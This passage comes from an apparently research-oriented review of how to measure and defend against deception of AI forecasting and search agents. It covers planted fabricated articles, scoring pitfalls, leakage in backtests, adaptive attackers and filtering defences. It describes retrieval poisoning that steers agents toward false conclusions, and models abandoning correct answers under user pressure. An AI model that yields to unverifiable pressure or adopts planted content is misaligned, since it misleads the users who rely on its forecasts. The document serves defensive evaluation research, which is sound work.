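When users cited a source that the model could not look up, five of the seven models gave way more readily and four became worse at discriminating. Stronger wording had little further effect. Only the two GPT-6 models discriminated well. Telling models to change an answer only for verifiable reasons mostly affected how readily they gave way, and it improved discrimination in only one model.

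Firm rules worked better than judgement in a second experiment, where the models were customer-service agents allowed to change an account only after the system had verified the user. Five of the seven models never broke this rule, including some that had readily abandoned correct answers in the first experiment. The agents could see whether verification had succeeded, so they did not have to judge the user's honesty, but a forecaster reading the news has no equivalent signal.

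### Models as receivers in communication games

Another experiment by Wu and colleagues resembles a cheap-talk game. Two players estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in an image. The second player, who had a harder image, could revise its answer after either receiving advice that the first player chose to give or secretly seeing the first player's actual answer.

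GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each playing both roles, shifted their answers less towards the other player's advice than towards an answer they secretly observed. They also shifted more when the players shared a reward than when the players competed. Both responses are sensible, since a competitor may give bad advice but has no reason to write down a wrong answer in private. When the models reasoned step by step, they relied more on the other player, moving more than 60% of the way towards that player's number in three of four cases. People moved about 34% of the way for advice and 37% for observed answers.

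Other studies provide less evidence about how models respond as receivers. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested models only as senders, but they found a similar gap between what models could do and what they did. Without guidance, the models simply added their bias to the true number. When the researchers told them how many intervals the best workable strategy had, reasoning models named a correct interval in 20–99% of messages, compared with at most 0.5% for non-reasoning models.

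*Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used models to solve persuasion games for both sides. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 reliably solved standard problems with known answers. They were given the rules and both sides' payoffs, so the result shows that they could calculate how a receiver should respond to a biased sender, but not that they would do so unprompted when the sender is the unnamed author of a news article.

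## How should resistance to deception be scored?

A forecaster that is misled by false articles can have the same average accuracy as one that isn't. Evaluators therefore need other measures of resistance to deception, but a system can score well on most existing ones by searching badly or ignoring the news.

### Why average accuracy can hide the harm

Zhang and Stadie compared their stock forecasts with what share prices later did. Fabricated articles left average accuracy almost unchanged, but only because two large effects cancelled out:

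| Questions | Right direction without the article | Right direction with the article |
|---|---|---|
| Article pointed the wrong way (87) | 50% | 15% |
| Article pointed the right way (96) | 46% | 86% |
| All 183 | 48% | 52% |

Nobody could know in advance which way prices would move, so about half of the articles pointed the right way by luck. A forecaster that had read the article was right mostly when the article was. If h is the share of articles that point the right way, then

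Accuracy with the article = 0.86h + 0.15(1 − h)

In this test the deceiver was right 52% of the time (h = 52%), which gives an accuracy of 52%. If h were 70%, accuracy would rise to 65%, and an evaluator who looked only at the average would conclude that the false articles had helped. A company that hides its insolvency always argues against the truth, so h is zero and accuracy falls to 15%.

The pattern also appeared on questions that Zhang and Stadie did not write. On ForecastBench's questions about 37 stocks, accuracy fell from 51% to 27% when the article was wrong and rose from 59% to 88% when it was right.

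The Brier score has the same problem. Five fabricated articles supporting Yes worsened the score of Lu and Zhang's best forecaster from 0.184 to 0.432, while five supporting No improved it slightly, to 0.177.

To see why, call the clean forecast p and the outcome y, which is 1 or 0. Let d be +1 if the deceiver argues for Yes and −1 if the deceiver argues for No, and let s be how far the forecast moves in that direction. The Brier score then changes by

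(p + ds − y)² − (p − y)² = s² − 2s × d(y − p)

The term d(y − p) is positive when the deceiver pushes the forecast towards the truth and negative when it pushes the forecast away. If the direction of the push is unrelated to the forecaster's errors, this term averages zero and only s² remains, so moving every forecast by 0.2 worsens the average score by only 0.04. If the average of d(y − p) is more than half of s, false articles improve the score.

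Lu and Zhang's forecaster gave an average probability of 0.39, but only 15% of the events happened, so its forecasts were 0.24 too high on average. The articles for Yes raised them by another 0.29. If every forecast had moved by that average amount, the formula would give a score about 0.22 worse, and the actual score was 0.25 worse. The articles for No lowered the forecasts by 0.08, which by the same calculation should have improved the score by 0.03 and actually improved it by 0.01. The false articles for No helped only because they offset the forecaster's existing bias, and they would have harmed a forecaster whose probabilities were right on average.

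### What the usual measures miss

Researchers who study deception mostly use four other measures. Each has a weakness that lets a poor system look resistant:

| Measure | Formula | How a poor system can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Net shift | Average s with deceptive articles − average s with placebo articles | It already leans the deceiver's way and has little room to move |
| Reversal | Opposed forecasts that switch sides / all opposed forecasts | Its forecasts are so extreme that they move a long way without crossing 0.5 |
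| Adoption | Exposure × adoption among exposed runs | Its search misses many documents, true and false |
| Loss split by outcome | Attacked loss − clean loss, where the deceiver was wrong | Its clean forecasts are so poor that it has little to lose |

Counting reversals can rank errors in the wrong order. Suppose an event does not happen. Moving a forecast from 0.05 to 0.45 adds 0.20 to its Brier score but does not count as a reversal, while moving it from 0.45 to 0.55 adds only 0.10 and does count as one. Reversals also leave out forecasts that agreed with the deceiver from the start. In Zhang and Stadie's stock test, 90% of those forecasts still agreed with the deceiver when the article was added, compared with 83% when they were rerun without it, so the article also kept some forecasts from changing.

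A research agent's resistance to deception is better measured by whether it adopts planted content than by how many planted pages it retrieves or cites. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) similarly counts a failure when the agent turns manipulated content into a claim, recommendation or action that the user is expected to trust.

Because adoption combines searching with judgement, Zhu and colleagues split the gap between their two agents into these parts:

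Gap due to searching = difference in exposure × average adoption among exposed runs

Gap due to judgement = difference in adoption among exposed runs × average exposure

With the model Intern-S1-Pro, DeerFlow adopted false conclusions 21 percentage points more often than WebThinker, and differences in searching accounted for 17.3 of those points. With Qwen3.5, the gap was 10 points, all of it due to differences in judgement.

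Splitting losses by outcome measures the harm most directly, but it needs a known outcome and uses only some of the questions. The result also depends on how good the forecaster was before the deception. Zhang and Stadie's clean stock forecasts were no better than a coin toss, so accuracy could have fallen by only about 50 points, even if every later forecast had been wrong.

*JevAdvBench* (2026), a test of a decision-making model called Jev, attacks only questions that the model first answers correctly, so it doesn't count errors the model had already made. This makes systems harder to compare, because a weak system may answer only the easy questions correctly and then look resistant because easy answers are hard to change. A fair comparison would use only the questions that both systems first answered correctly.

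### Why genuine news must count too

A forecaster that ignored all news would have a net shift of zero and no reversals. On Lu and Zhang's questions, it would even have looked accurate. Their standard forecaster scored 0.159 without articles and 0.250 with them (lower is better), because almost any coverage raised its probabilities. Market prices, which reflect what traders have read, scored 0.074, so the news was probably worth reading for anyone who could use it well.

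A shift of zero is also the wrong target. In the earlier Tether calculation, if one source in ten was hostile, a forecaster that started at 15% should have moved to 64% after one uncheckable report. When such a report is false, the evaluator will record a reversal, even though the forecaster updated correctly on the information it had.

Psychologists faced the same problem when studying misinformation. *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that a study using only false headlines cannot distinguish people who spot falsehoods from people who distrust everything. Training that lowered belief in true and false news equally would look like a success in such a study, but it could do more harm than good because people see far more true news than false. It might also help a deceiver who wants people to distrust everything.

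This seems to have happened with Bad News, an online game that over a million people have played to learn how misinformation works. Early studies found that players rated fake headlines as less reliable afterwards. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a re-analysis in which the game made players more sceptical in general but, in all but two cases, did not improve their ability to tell true headlines from false ones. One exception was a study of 1,002 people in India, which used different headlines before and after the game. When Seabrooke and colleagues repeated it with 150 Indian participants and rotated the headlines, the improvement disappeared. A few other recent studies found small gains.

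AI security research often has the same gap. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that most evaluations report how many attacks a defence stops but not how much legitimate behaviour it blocks. A defence that stops 95% of attacks is of little use if it also blocks 40% of normal activity.

### Separating judgement from general trust

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, separates the two things that these studies confuse. Let H be the share of genuine reports that a system trusts and F the share of deceptive reports that it trusts. Then

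Discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

General trust = ½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Basta and colleagues used the first formula, with the same z function, to score responses to pressure from users. Discrimination is zero when the system trusts both kinds of report equally often. General trust is zero when the system rejects genuine reports as often as it accepts deceptive ones, and negative when it rejects genuine reports more often than it accepts deceptive ones. *GeoContext* (2026), which tests whether AI models can verify claims about where a photograph was taken, uses the same approach because a model that rejects every claim is right about all the false ones.

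Zhang and Stadie's detection test, in which models judged news passages one at a time, gives these values:

| Model | Genuine passages trusted | Fabricated passages trusted | Discrimination | General trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 58% | 0% | 3.0 | −1.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 47% | 0% | 2.7 | −1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 0% | 2.3 | −1.6 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 80% | 8% | 2.2 | −0.3 |

If the test had contained only fabricated passages, GLM would have come last and the other three models would have tied for first. With genuine news included, GLM discriminated about as well as Claude, but Claude rejected more than three times as much genuine news as GLM. The discrimination values are approximate for the three models that caught every fabrication, because a rate of 0% has no finite z value and the calculation uses a standard correction that adds half an error.

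A simpler measure subtracts the share of false reports trusted from the share of true ones. Guay and colleagues recommend using this difference as the main result, then examining each share separately. Seabrooke and colleagues object that the difference still mixes a reader's judgement with their general level of trust. For example, a reader who believes 80% of true reports and 40% of false ones has the same discrimination (1.1) as one who believes 97% and 78%, but the first scores 40 points on this measure and the second scores 19.

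Seabrooke and colleagues instead use the full range of each person's ratings, measuring the area under a curve that plots H against F at every possible cut-off. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half, so it does not depend on which cut-off the reader uses. The measure would be easy to apply to AI systems, which can give a probability that each article is genuine.

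Changing a system's instructions may affect how much it trusts sources in general much more than how well it judges them. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models different standing instructions and measured how well they refused harmful requests while answering harmless ones. All 13 refused more readily under instructions that stressed refusal than under ones that stressed answering. The instructions had smaller and less consistent effects on how well the models told harmful requests from harmless ones. Refusing requests is a different task from judging news, but the result is a reason to check whether a forecaster told to be sceptical has become more discerning or just harder to persuade.

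The formulas can also use a forecaster's decisions instead of what it says about each article. In Zhang and Stadie's study, a fabricated article changed 64% of stock decisions and a genuine one changed 22%. If a changed decision counts as trust, discrimination is −1.1, meaning false news had more influence than true news. That figure is unfair to the forecaster because the genuine articles were not written to settle the question. A fair comparison needs genuine and fabricated articles that would matter equally if true.

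Evaluators can also test openness to correction and resistance to deception on separate questions. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) gave models valid evidence when their medical answers were wrong and pressured them when their answers were right. Models that accepted corrections more readily also tended to give in more to pressure. But the pressure contained no evidence, so keeping the original answer was always correct. A false article is understandably harder to resist because it offers what looks like evidence.

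### How much deception makes scepticism worthwhile

Discrimination shows how well a system can tell sources apart, but not how much it should trust them. That depends on how common deception is and what each kind of error costs. If r is the share of questions on which a deceptive article reaches the system, then

Expected loss = (1 − r) × loss without deception + r × loss with deception

In an invented example, a trusting forecaster has a Brier score of 0.10 without deception and 0.50 with it. A sceptical forecaster misses some genuine news and scores 0.12 without deception, but only 0.20 with it. A third forecaster ignores the news and scores 0.16 either way.

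| Questions with deception | Trusting | Sceptical | Ignores the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.160 |
| 1% | 0.104 | 0.121 | 0.160 |
| 5% | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.160 |
| 10% | 0.140 | 0.128 | 0.160 |
| 25% | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.160 |
| 60% | 0.340 | 0.168 | 0.160 |

The sceptical forecaster loses an extra 0.02 on ordinary questions and saves 0.30 on deceptive ones. The two forecasters are equally good when

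r = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.30) = 6.25%

Above that rate, the sceptical forecaster is the better choice. Ignoring the news is best only if deception affects more than half of all questions.

*Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, 2022) uses a similar calculation to argue for more effort to raise trust in reliable news. Its simulated score rises when people accept reliable information and falls when they accept misinformation. According to Nieman Lab (2022), a 1% increase in acceptance of reliable information improved the score more than eliminating belief in misinformation. That is plausible when misinformation is rare. For example, if people believed 30% of misinformation, the two changes would improve the score equally when about 3% of news was false.

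The argument is weaker for a forecaster that someone has a reason to deceive, because deceivers choose questions on which an error does a lot of harm. If an error on a deceptive question does ten times as much harm as one on an ordinary question, the break-even rate in the invented example falls from 6.25% to about 0.7%. The rate of deception may also depend on the forecaster, since people have more reason to try to deceive a system that is easy to mislead.

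Nobody knows the true rate for most kinds of question, so an evaluator can report the break-even rate and let users compare it with their own situation. Someone who forecasts national elections may face a very different rate from someone who forecasts the share prices of small companies. Guay and colleagues advise researchers to fix the weights for true and false items before an experiment, so they can't choose weights that favour their own method.

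### When a more accurate forecaster is easier to mislead

Lu and Zhang's two versions of one forecaster show how much the choice of measure can matter. The calibrated version is the stricter forecaster described earlier, which also had instructions to rely on base rates:

| Brier score or shift | Standard version | Calibrated version |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Brier score | 0.250 | 0.184 |
| Net shift towards Yes | 0.18 | 0.22 |
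| Brier score with articles for Yes | 0.451 | 0.432 |
| Brier score with articles for No | 0.217 | 0.177 |
| Brier score with articles against each clean forecast | 0.346 | 0.372 |

False articles moved the calibrated version's forecasts further, which an evaluator who saw only the clean scores would miss. Much of its advantage came from giving lower probabilities on questions where the answer was usually No. It had become less biased, with its average forecast falling from 0.49 to 0.39, but not much better at weighing evidence. Its score for ranking events by likelihood rose only from 0.72 to 0.74, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

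Lu and Zhang conclude that the calibrated version is more vulnerable, which is true of how far its forecasts move. But it still had the better score when every article argued for Yes or every article argued for No. It did worse only when the articles opposed each clean forecast. Even against that kind of deception, the break-even formula favours the calibrated version unless deceptive articles affect more than about 72% of questions:

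r = (0.250 − 0.184) / [(0.250 − 0.184) + (0.372 − 0.346)] = 0.72

A user choosing between these two should therefore usually pick the calibrated version. The larger shift matters more to someone deciding what to fix, because it points to a weakness that better calibration did not remove.

### Average case or worst case?

Averaging a forecaster's scores across different kinds of deception makes sense if they occur in known proportions. But a deceiver who can question a public forecaster can try several approaches and use the one that works best, so the average may greatly overstate the forecaster's resistance to deception.

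Zhu and colleagues' two agents compare differently under average and worst-case scoring. Averaged over the three times at which false documents arrived, WebThinker adopted 51% of the false conclusions and DeerFlow adopted 62%. In the worst case, when the documents arrived just before the report, WebThinker had no advantage. Few outsiders can arrange that timing, so a worst-case score should cover only conditions that a deceiver could plausibly control.

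*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) studies broken sensors rather than deceptive sources, but its reporting method would suit both. It gives each system's error on clean data alongside its error in the worst scenario, and checks whether ranking by the average would change the result.

Random variation alone can produce a high worst-case failure rate. Suppose an evaluator tries five methods of deception that have no effect, and counts a question as a failure if the forecast changes sides under any of them. If 12% of forecasts change sides by chance on each run, as with one of Lu and Zhang's forecasters, about 47% of questions will appear to fail. Adding more methods would raise this figure, so worst-case scores are not comparable between tests that use different numbers of methods.

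*JevAdvBench* reduces this problem by asking each question three times before the attack and three times after it. It counts an attack as successful only if at least two of the later answers are wrong. Jev was also very consistent, with 4 wrong answers in 2,388 clean calls. News forecasters' answers vary much more, so they may need more repetitions.

Even a careful worst-case score covers only the methods that the evaluator tried. The survey of agent security notes that most tests use a fixed attack, while real adversaries adapt to what they observe, and defences usually do worse against them.

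### Scoring answers or scoring the use of sources

A forecaster can reach the right answer by believing a false article, as many of Zhang and Stadie's forecasters did when the article happened to support the correct answer. A score based only on outcomes would reward that mistake, so some evaluators also examine how a system uses its sources.

*The Synthetic Web* (2026) records an agent's searches and the pages it reads, as well as its final answer. This shows whether an agent looked for confirmation after it found a false article at the top of its results. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) turns such records into a score:

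Investigative efficiency = sum over the first 25 steps of 0.95ᵗ⁻¹ × value of the page visited at step t

The test gives 1 point for a page its designers consider necessary, 0.5 for the page that introduces the case, and nothing for any page off their list. A necessary page adds the full 1 point if the agent finds it at the first step, but only 0.63 at the tenth. An agent gets no credit for finding a useful denial that the designers did not expect, and it can ignore what a listed page says and still get full credit for visiting it. The test also checks specific claims in the agent's reasoning against known facts and the pages it visited. This check catches invented details but would probably miss a false detail copied from a planted page.

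More searching can also make a false conclusion worse. When Zhang and Stadie's version of the AIA Forecaster did its own searching, the supervisor replaced the agents' average in 15 of 180 runs. In 11 of those, its extra searches returned the fabricated article and it moved the forecast towards it. An evaluator who gave credit for seeking further evidence would have rewarded all 11.

Written explanations are also unreliable evidence of good judgement, because models often mention a doubt without adjusting their forecasts for it. A more direct test is to change one fact about the source and keep the article the same. For example, an evaluator could give the system the same report of a reserve shortfall twice, once from an author with no stake in the company and once from an author who has bet on its insolvency. If the forecast is the same both times, the system has not taken the author's motive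 into account, even if its explanation mentions it.

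## How can a fair test be built when the truth is hidden or late?

To score how well a system resists deception, an evaluator has to know what was true and, ideally, which sources were trying to mislead. Deceivers try to hide both, and a forecast's outcome may not be known for months. Evaluators can wait for the outcome, invent the falsehoods themselves, reuse deceptions that courts or archives later exposed, or build a simulated world where other agents are rewarded for misleading the system.

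| Source of the truth | Strengths | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Events that resolve | The evidence is real, and nobody knows the answer in advance | The outcome doesn't show which sources lied, and measuring skill takes hundreds of questions |
| Claims that experimenters invent | Experimenters know which document is false and can remove it | Nobody on the web has denied the claim, and no real deceiver wrote it |
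| Past deceptions exposed later | Real deceivers wrote the documents, with money or power at stake | The model has probably read how the story ended |
| Simulated worlds with paid deceivers | Experimenters know every source's motives and what it withheld | The deceivers may not behave like people |

Real outcomes alone can't measure deception, because a forecaster can reach the right answer by believing a false report. Zhang and Stadie therefore also used invented events. An invented event, such as a regulator fining a company, could actually happen, so they searched for reports of each one up to 30 days after the forecast date, and one of them reviewed the 19 articles that the search flagged.

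Simulated deceivers may be too easy to see through. The models in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' cheap-talk experiment mostly just added their bias to the true number, and professional deceivers are unlikely to be that predictable.

### A frozen archive of real questions

A frozen archive of web pages lets evaluators compare forecasting agents on the same evidence, even when the tests are months apart. Liptay and colleagues built Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2) for this purpose. It has 1,417 yes-or-no questions about real events between October and December 2025 and about 15 million saved pages, or roughly 10,000 per question. Agents search and read these pages much as they would the live web.

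According to Liptay and colleagues, BTF-2 can detect a difference of 0.004 in average Brier score. An agent would improve its score by that much if it replaced a forecast of 50% with the right answer on about 23 of the 1,417 questions. The smallest significant difference in their main comparisons was 0.007 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.011), so 0.004 is probably close to the smallest difference the benchmark can detect.

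Even a test that precise would miss rare deception. If false articles misled an agent on one question in 200 and worsened its score on that question by 0.4, its average score would worsen by only 0.002. Testers therefore have to plant false documents on many questions instead of waiting for deceivers to supply them.

Evaluators can also use BTF-2 to test judgement separately from search. When agents did their own research, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.131 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.143 (lower is better). When both models received the same research summaries and could not search, Gemini did better, scoring 0.141 to Claude's 0.153. An evaluator could put a false report into the summaries to test judgement, and into the archive to test the whole system. FutureSearch, the company behind BTF-2, has published a research summary for nearly every question, so other researchers could start without the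 full archive.

BTF-2 has no planted documents, so an evaluator would have to add them and compare clean, attacked and placebo runs. The archive would also need denials from those the false documents accuse, because a real company would often respond within hours. Finally, someone would have to record who wrote each important page and what they stood to gain.

Those records would be useful even without planted documents, because the archive already contains many sources with a stake in the outcome. The agent relied too heavily on the union's threat in the Nigerian strike question, and too little on the finance minister's statement in a question about Brazil. The minister had called a bill on the circular economy a government priority, and the UN climate summit Brazil was about to host gave the government a strong reason to pass it soon. In its first run, the agent made 17 searches, none of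 them about the summit or the climate, and gave the bill a 30% chance. The lower house passed it 12 days before the summit opened. A test containing only empty threats would reward an agent for disbelieving every politician, so the test also needs statements like the minister's.

### Knowledge from after the forecast date

A backtest is fair only if the system can't look up the answer. Many evaluators have relied on search engines' date filters to prevent this, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, 2025) warned that later information leaks into backtests in many ways. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, 2026) measured the problem on 393 settled Metaculus questions. They asked Google only for pages from before each question opened, but a third of the pages it returned contained later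 information. For 71% of questions, at least one page strongly hinted at the answer, and for 41%, at least one stated it outright. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

The information leaked in several ways. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. A list of related stories beside a 2016 article mentioned a North Korean launch in December 2023, though the article itself contained nothing new. Another page was labeled as last updated in 2020 but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. A timeline of US-Iran conflict ran to 2025 without listing a war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

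El Lahib and colleagues then tested a model on 93 questions for which at least one page revealed the answer. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 0.108 with pages that leaked strong hints or the answer. The effect on a typical test would be smaller, because the researchers chose questions with known leaks.

Leaks are especially damaging in a test of deception, because a later page may expose the lie. A forecaster that seems to see through the false Walmart announcement may have read Walmart's denial. Even a frozen archive can leak a little through the order of its search results. El Lahib and colleagues note that the first Bench to the Future used live Google rankings to order its saved pages, and BTF-2 uses the same search system. Google may have moved a discredited article down the list by the time of the test.

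Lu and Zhang applied their cutoff to crawl dates, when a program collecting web pages saved each copy, instead of publication dates. The publication dates in their archive ran from 1995 to 2029, although the collection covered only June 2024 to September 2025. A publisher can put any date on an article, or rewrite it later and keep the old date, but a copy saved in March can't contain news of what happened in April. The disadvantage is that an evaluator has to leave out articles that were online before the cutoff but hadn't yet been saved. Lu and Zhang found no violations of their cutoff among 10,000 retrieved articles.

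Limiting sources by crawl date doesn't remove what a model learned in training. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) treats that knowledge as a separate kind of leak. BTF-2 therefore can't fairly test models trained on text from after its questions began, and Liptay and colleagues expect to replace it periodically.

Evaluators can test whether a model already knows an outcome by asking about the event without giving it any documents. Zhang and Stadie asked five models about 20 dated events from 2026, and all five answered "unknown" every time. In a similar check on 18 prediction-market questions, Grok 4.20 gave one correct outcome, but it may have guessed, since the market had put that outcome at 70%. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of models that read central banks' statements, points out that a model that doesn't know the outcome still doesn't guess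 at random. The study therefore also compares versions of one model family trained on data up to different dates. If only the versions with data from after an event do well on it, they are probably remembering the outcome.

### Can exposed deceptions serve as tests?

Memory is a much bigger problem with famous historical cases. An evaluator could give a research agent the tobacco industry's 1954 pamphlet and the studies available that year, then ask whether smoking causes cancer. But the training data of any current model almost certainly includes the answer, along with accounts of how the companies hid it. A correct report would therefore show recall of this history rather than an ability to detect deception in a new industry's pamphlet.

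The evaluator could disguise the case by changing the product, the companies and the decade. A model might still recognise the familiar story of an industry that funds research to calm health fears. To check for this, the evaluator could write a second version in which the product is safe and the industry publishes everything it finds. A model that labels both versions deceptive is either matching the familiar story or treating every company as deceptive.

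An evaluator could use recent deceptions that were exposed after the model's training ended, so that the model can't have learned the outcome in training. But deceptions that are exposed quickly are not typical. The false bid for Avon collapsed the same day, whereas the evidence of Monsanto's role in the Roundup review took 17 years to become public. For older cases, the evaluator could use a model trained only on text from before the exposure, but it might be much weaker than current models, and its results might not apply to them. The evaluator could also use obscure cases, provided the model can't give the outcome without seeing the documents.

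The chatbot audits by NPR and Demos are the closest published examples, because they used claims that real propagandists had spread. But NewsGuard had already refuted all the stories NPR used, so NPR's audit tested whether chatbots would find and accept a correction, not whether they would have doubted a story on the day it appeared. None of the nine security benchmarks that Luo and colleagues compare is described as using records of an exposed corporate or government deception.

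### When the answer itself is corrupted

Even when a test uses real events, someone has to report what happened, and a deceiver may influence that report. A small change to the report can be enough, as a November 2025 dispute on the prediction market Polymarket shows. People were betting on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by 15 November. According to a copy of the rules in Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohard by November 15*, the answer was Yes if an online map from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research organisation in Washington, showed any part of one intersection in red by the deadline. Any later loss of control would not count, so a brief edit to the map was enough for a Yes.

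The intersection turned red on the map, the market paid out, and the red shading disappeared. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that people had bet $1.3 million in the market and that some stood to profit by up to 33,000%. On 17 November ISW (2025) acknowledged an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" and apologised, but did not mention betting. The next day it removed a researcher's name from its website. One unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that the researcher had been fired, but ISW did not confirm this.

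These accounts don't establish who made the edit, why, or whether that person had placed a bet. They also give different times for it. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts the edit just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, which was early morning in Washington, while ISW dates it to the following night.

A profit of 33,000% implies a market probability of about 0.3% for Yes before the ruling. A forecaster that gave the same probability would have a Brier score of 0.994 under the market's ruling, and almost zero if the answer had been No. In a test of 100 questions, this one ruling would worsen the forecaster's average score by about 0.01, more than twice the difference that BTF-2 is meant to detect. With 1,417 questions, the average would worsen by only 0.0007.

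A trader whose bet is settled by a war map needs to forecast what that map will show, including the chance that someone tampers with it. An evaluator who cares about the war itself should wait some days before settling the question and compare several independent maps. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) now notes on its map whether the day's changes are final, and it objects to the use of its maps to settle bets.

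AI systems that settle questions can also be misled. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents settled the 1,499 questions that BTF-2 comes from. Three agents running Gemini 3 Pro looked up each outcome, and an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 checked again when they disagreed. An expert reviewed 100 of the answers and found two that were wrong and two for questions the agents should have cancelled. Bosse and colleagues noticed that Gemini tended to accept search snippets at face value, without checking whether the question's rules allowed that source. One planted page could therefore mislead both the forecaster and the agents that settle the question, and the forecaster would then get credit for believing it.

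Liptay and colleagues later removed questions whose answers looked doubtful. In a test of deception, people should also check the answers against sources that the forecaster did not read. The expert in Bosse and colleagues' study took an average of 13 minutes per question, so checking all of BTF-2 at that rate would take about 300 hours.

### Why a fixed set of falsehoods overstates safety

A fixed set of planted documents doesn't capture how a real deceiver can try a different kind of article when one kind fails. In Zhang and Stadie's detection test, three models flagged nearly every invented article but only about a third of genuine articles in which one fact had been changed. A test using only invented articles would have overestimated how well the models detect falsehoods.

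Luo and colleagues report that defences for research agents have not yet been tested systematically against attackers who adapt. Such a test needs a team that plays the deceiver, sees the system's answers and revises its documents in response. The team could practise on one set of questions with a fixed number of attempts, then use its best method once on a new set. Scoring only the new set prevents the team from counting answers it reversed by luck during practice. Repeating the test with different numbers of practice attempts would show how quickly the system's resistance falls as attempts increase.

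If evaluators publish the planted documents, developers might train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a model could then recognise their style without judging sources any better. Lu and Zhang released their testing software but not their fabricated articles, and Zhang and Stadie share theirs only under a research agreement. Since secrecy makes results harder to check, evaluators could publish some documents as examples and keep the rest private for scoring.

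Zhang and Stadie ruled out a test on the live web because it would have required publishing fabricated financial news, which traders might act on and other websites might copy. Without such a test, researchers don't know how often search services would pick up false articles, or how soon. They could estimate this safely by publishing new, truthful pages and recording when agents begin to retrieve them.

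Private tests have their own weakness, because the size of the document collection and the ranking method affect how easily a planted page reaches the agent. Luo and colleagues call for shared snapshots of the web in which researchers can swap ranking methods and insert documents in a standard way.

### Which deceptions the benchmarks neglect

Only three of the nine benchmarks that Luo and colleagues compare focus on misleading pages that search agents may find. Others test hidden instructions, harmful requests, leaks of private data or manipulated rankings, and one covers 14 types of attack on agents. The largest of the three, HAE-GEO, has 72,039 clean pages and 770 false ones at each of three levels of deception. Agents were worse at recognising suspicious evidence when false pages supported each other.

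Selective truth was central to the tobacco and antidepressant cases, but benchmarks cover it less. Luo and colleagues cite one study, Lazy Grounding, that lowered agents' accuracy using only true content. Going by their descriptions, none of the nine benchmarks tests agents against vagueness, silence or a slowly built reputation.

Testing how a system handles true but selectively reported evidence requires the complete set of evidence, which a simulation can supply. In Weatherall and colleagues' model, a new treatment works 55% of the time if it is better than the old one and 45% if it is worse. Suppose 20 scientists each try it on ten patients, and a rival company sends the system only the five unfavourable studies, which together have 16 more failures than successes. A system that starts at 50% and takes these studies at face value gives the new treatment only a 4% chance of being better.

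Now suppose the system also knows that there were 20 studies and that the rival sent every unfavourable one. The other 15 must then have had at least as many successes as failures. The chance of such a result is 74% per study if the new treatment is better and 50% if it is worse. The odds that the new treatment is better are therefore

(0.45/0.55)¹⁶ × (0.738/0.496)¹⁵ ≈ 16

This is a probability of about 94%. The evaluator can compare the system's answer with both figures and run a control in which a neutral source sends five randomly chosen studies.

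An evaluator can test how a system interprets silence by keeping the documents the same and changing what the system knows about missing ones. In the earlier example of company audits, the estimate for a silent company should be about 0.41 if half of all companies have an audit, but only 0.09 if 99% do. A system that gives the same estimate in both cases is not using the audit rate to interpret silence.

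Reputation is harder to test because the test requires a series of linked questions, whereas BTF-2 gives each question its own collection of pages. A series could follow the earlier newsletter example, with ten accurate reports and then a lie. Other series would need to end with a true report, so that a system can't score well by distrusting every source with a good record. At 11 questions per series, a set of 1,000 questions would allow only about 90 tests of reputation.

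## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A defence against planted documents can keep them away from the model or limit how much any one of them changes the answer. Both approaches also affect genuine news, so evaluators need to test a defence with and without deception. Some of the decisions that change when a defence is added would have changed by chance. When Zhang and Stadie ran an undefended forecaster twice on the same stock questions, with no fabricated article, 18% of its decisions changed. If 27% of decisions change with a defence in place, the defence accounts for only about nine of those percentage points.

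### Filtering out suspicious passages

Microsoft and NVIDIA offer tools that screen retrieved text for problems such as hidden instructions and private data before a model uses it. Zhang and Stadie applied the same idea to fabricated news. The forecasting model read each of its five passages separately, dropped any it judged fabricated and forecast from the rest. In 5% of cases it dropped all five and forecast from the question alone.

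The filter removed 99.7% of the fabricated articles and cut the share of opposing forecasts that reversed from 74% to 23%, close to the 20% that reverse without the article. On ForecastBench's stock questions, the filter eliminated the loss of accuracy caused by articles that pointed the wrong way.

The filter also removed 34% of the genuine passages, and 47% of the genuine new articles that Zhang and Stadie had added for comparison. Forecasters search mainly to find recent news, which the filter is worst at keeping. Accuracy on clean runs did not measurably fall, but the forecaster was right only about half the time to begin with, so it had little accuracy to lose. The filter did make the forecaster more cautious. Of the clean forecasts large enough for a trader to act on, only 37% were still large enough, and in the same direction, once the filter was on.

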